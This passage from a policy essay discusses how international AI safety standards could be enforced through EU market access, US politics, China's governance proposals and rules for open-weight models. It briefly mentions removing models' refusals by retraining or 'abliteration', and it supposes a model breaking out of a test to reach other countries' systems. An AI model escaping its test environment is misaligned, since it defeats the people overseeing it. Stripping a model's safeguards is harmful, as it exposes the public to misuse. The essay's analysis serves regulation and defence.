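As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose American developers create a 2 percent risk of a worldwide disaster each year, Chinese developers 1 percent, and everyone else 0.2 percent, or about 3.2 percent in total. Suppose also that a standard halves the risk from any developer that follows it. If the United States and China don't join and only developers elsewhere follow the standard, the total falls to 3.1 percent, which hardly justifies the diplomatic effort. If American companies also follow it to keep their foreign customers, the total falls to 2.1 percent. If Chinese companies do too, it falls to 1.6 percent. Most of the benefit in this example depends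 on whether customers abroad can make American companies comply.

The EU already uses access to its market to enforce its rules. The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms* reports the EU's position that AI companies must prove they comply in order to operate there. If Japan, Canada, Britain and others imposed the same duties, a developer would lose far more by refusing to comply. This pressure works on models that companies want to sell, but much less on research models that never leave the laboratory, which American inspectors would be best placed to check.

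The main danger for Europe is retaliation, which Trump has already threatened over competition law. The EU sells roughly €500 billion of goods a year to the United States, so an extra tariff of only 1 percent would add about €5 billion to their cost. That is more than three times the largest possible fine on the company with €50 billion in turnover. A Commission president may therefore decide to send another letter rather than put car exports at risk with a safety order.

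A common standard might reduce this danger. If ten governments issued the same order on the same day, Washington would have to punish all of them or look arbitrary, and tariffs on so many partners would raise prices for more American buyers. Leicht's objection still applies, because any one of the ten could win a better trade deal by dropping out. The order would be easier to defend in a case like the break-ins, where the companies admit what happened, than in a dispute over paperwork.

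The midterm elections have changed less than some Europeans hope. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, which can vote only on treaties the president has sent it. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and the Democrats are far short of that. Trump, who Uuk reports has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", is due to remain in office until January 2029.

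Congress could still question developers in public, fund the government's own AI testers and attach safety conditions to spending bills that the president wants to sign. California and New York could write the duties in a common standard into their own laws without a treaty, unless Congress or the courts stopped them. That would bring most of the leading developers under the standard at home, even without federal support.

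### What China says it wants

China's official texts are much more supportive of global governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 supports United Nations discussions on an international institution to govern AI. It also calls for testing and assessment based on risk, and says AI must always remain under human control. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters, and China published an action plan that again gave the UN a central role.

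The same texts contain conditions that would make enforcement difficult. The 2023 initiative stresses national sovereignty and every country's equal right to develop AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to disrupt supply chains, evidently a reference to American chip controls. Trager and colleagues' proposal to certify countries and ban trade with uncertified ones is close to what China says it opposes.

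These texts also do not offer foreign inspectors access to Chinese laboratories. China might accept a UN body that writes standards and shares research but leaves each government to check its own models. Other countries would then have to trust Chinese officials on whether a Chinese model had passed, and China would have to trust their officials in return. This arrangement might work for dangers that every government fears, but not when a government suspects its rival of hiding a military advantage.

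Chinese diplomats also have little to lose by supporting a global body while Washington blocks one. Other governments could test whether they mean it by proposing a specific, modest rule, such as requiring each country to report within five days any model that breaks out of a test and reaches another country's systems. Victims abroad could often tell if a report was missing. If China refused even this rule, its general support for governance would mean very little.

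The EU's power to restrict access to European customers gives it less influence over Chinese developers than over American ones. McNeil includes DeepSeek among the companies the AI Office will monitor, but a developer that earns little in Europe can ignore a threat to bar it from the market. Several Chinese companies also release the weights of their best-known models for free, and no regulator can easily recall them once people have downloaded them.

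### Models that nobody can recall

Suppose a developer publishes the parameters of a new model and thousands of people download them in the first week. A month later, the AI Office finds that the model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The office can order the developer to stop distributing the model, and websites in Europe may remove their copies, but the copies on private computers will keep working. If the developer has no office and few sales in Europe, the Commission may struggle even to collect a fine.

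The safeguards may not last either. A developer that sells access through its own servers can filter answers, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. But anyone who runs a downloaded model can skip the filters and retrain it to stop refusing, at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. In the Paris Declaration, developers acknowledge the risk from removing safeguards, including by "abliteration", a technique that suppresses a model's refusals. They promise nothing specific about it, and in the same sentence they stress the benefits of open-weight models for research and innovation.

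Open-weight models have real benefits. A hospital in Nairobi can run one on its own machines, keep patients' data in the building and keep using the model if a foreign government bans exports. Researchers can examine the model without asking permission, as the institutes did with Llama. A general ban on open-weight models would harm countries without a frontier developer most, and many of them would refuse to sign a standard that included one.

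A minimum standard could instead require a check before publication. A developer would remove the model's refusals and test it as an attacker would, and could publish it only if it fell below an agreed level of danger. If the model failed, the developer could still sell guarded access to it. Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data would help some models pass, because retraining a model to stop refusing is fairly easy, but teaching it knowledge it never had takes much more work.

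The rule would work only if the countries that host open-weight developers enforced it, and several of the most important developers are in China. If one of these developers published a dangerous model, other governments could still ask cloud companies not to run it. This would stop some misuse, because the largest models need more hardware than most people own, but it would not stop a well-funded group with its own chips.

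Until China joins, strict rules elsewhere mostly give governments time to prepare. If open-weight models gain a dangerous ability a year after closed models do, governments have that year to act. They can, for example, use the closed models to find and repair flaws in hospital software, and require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check what their customers order.
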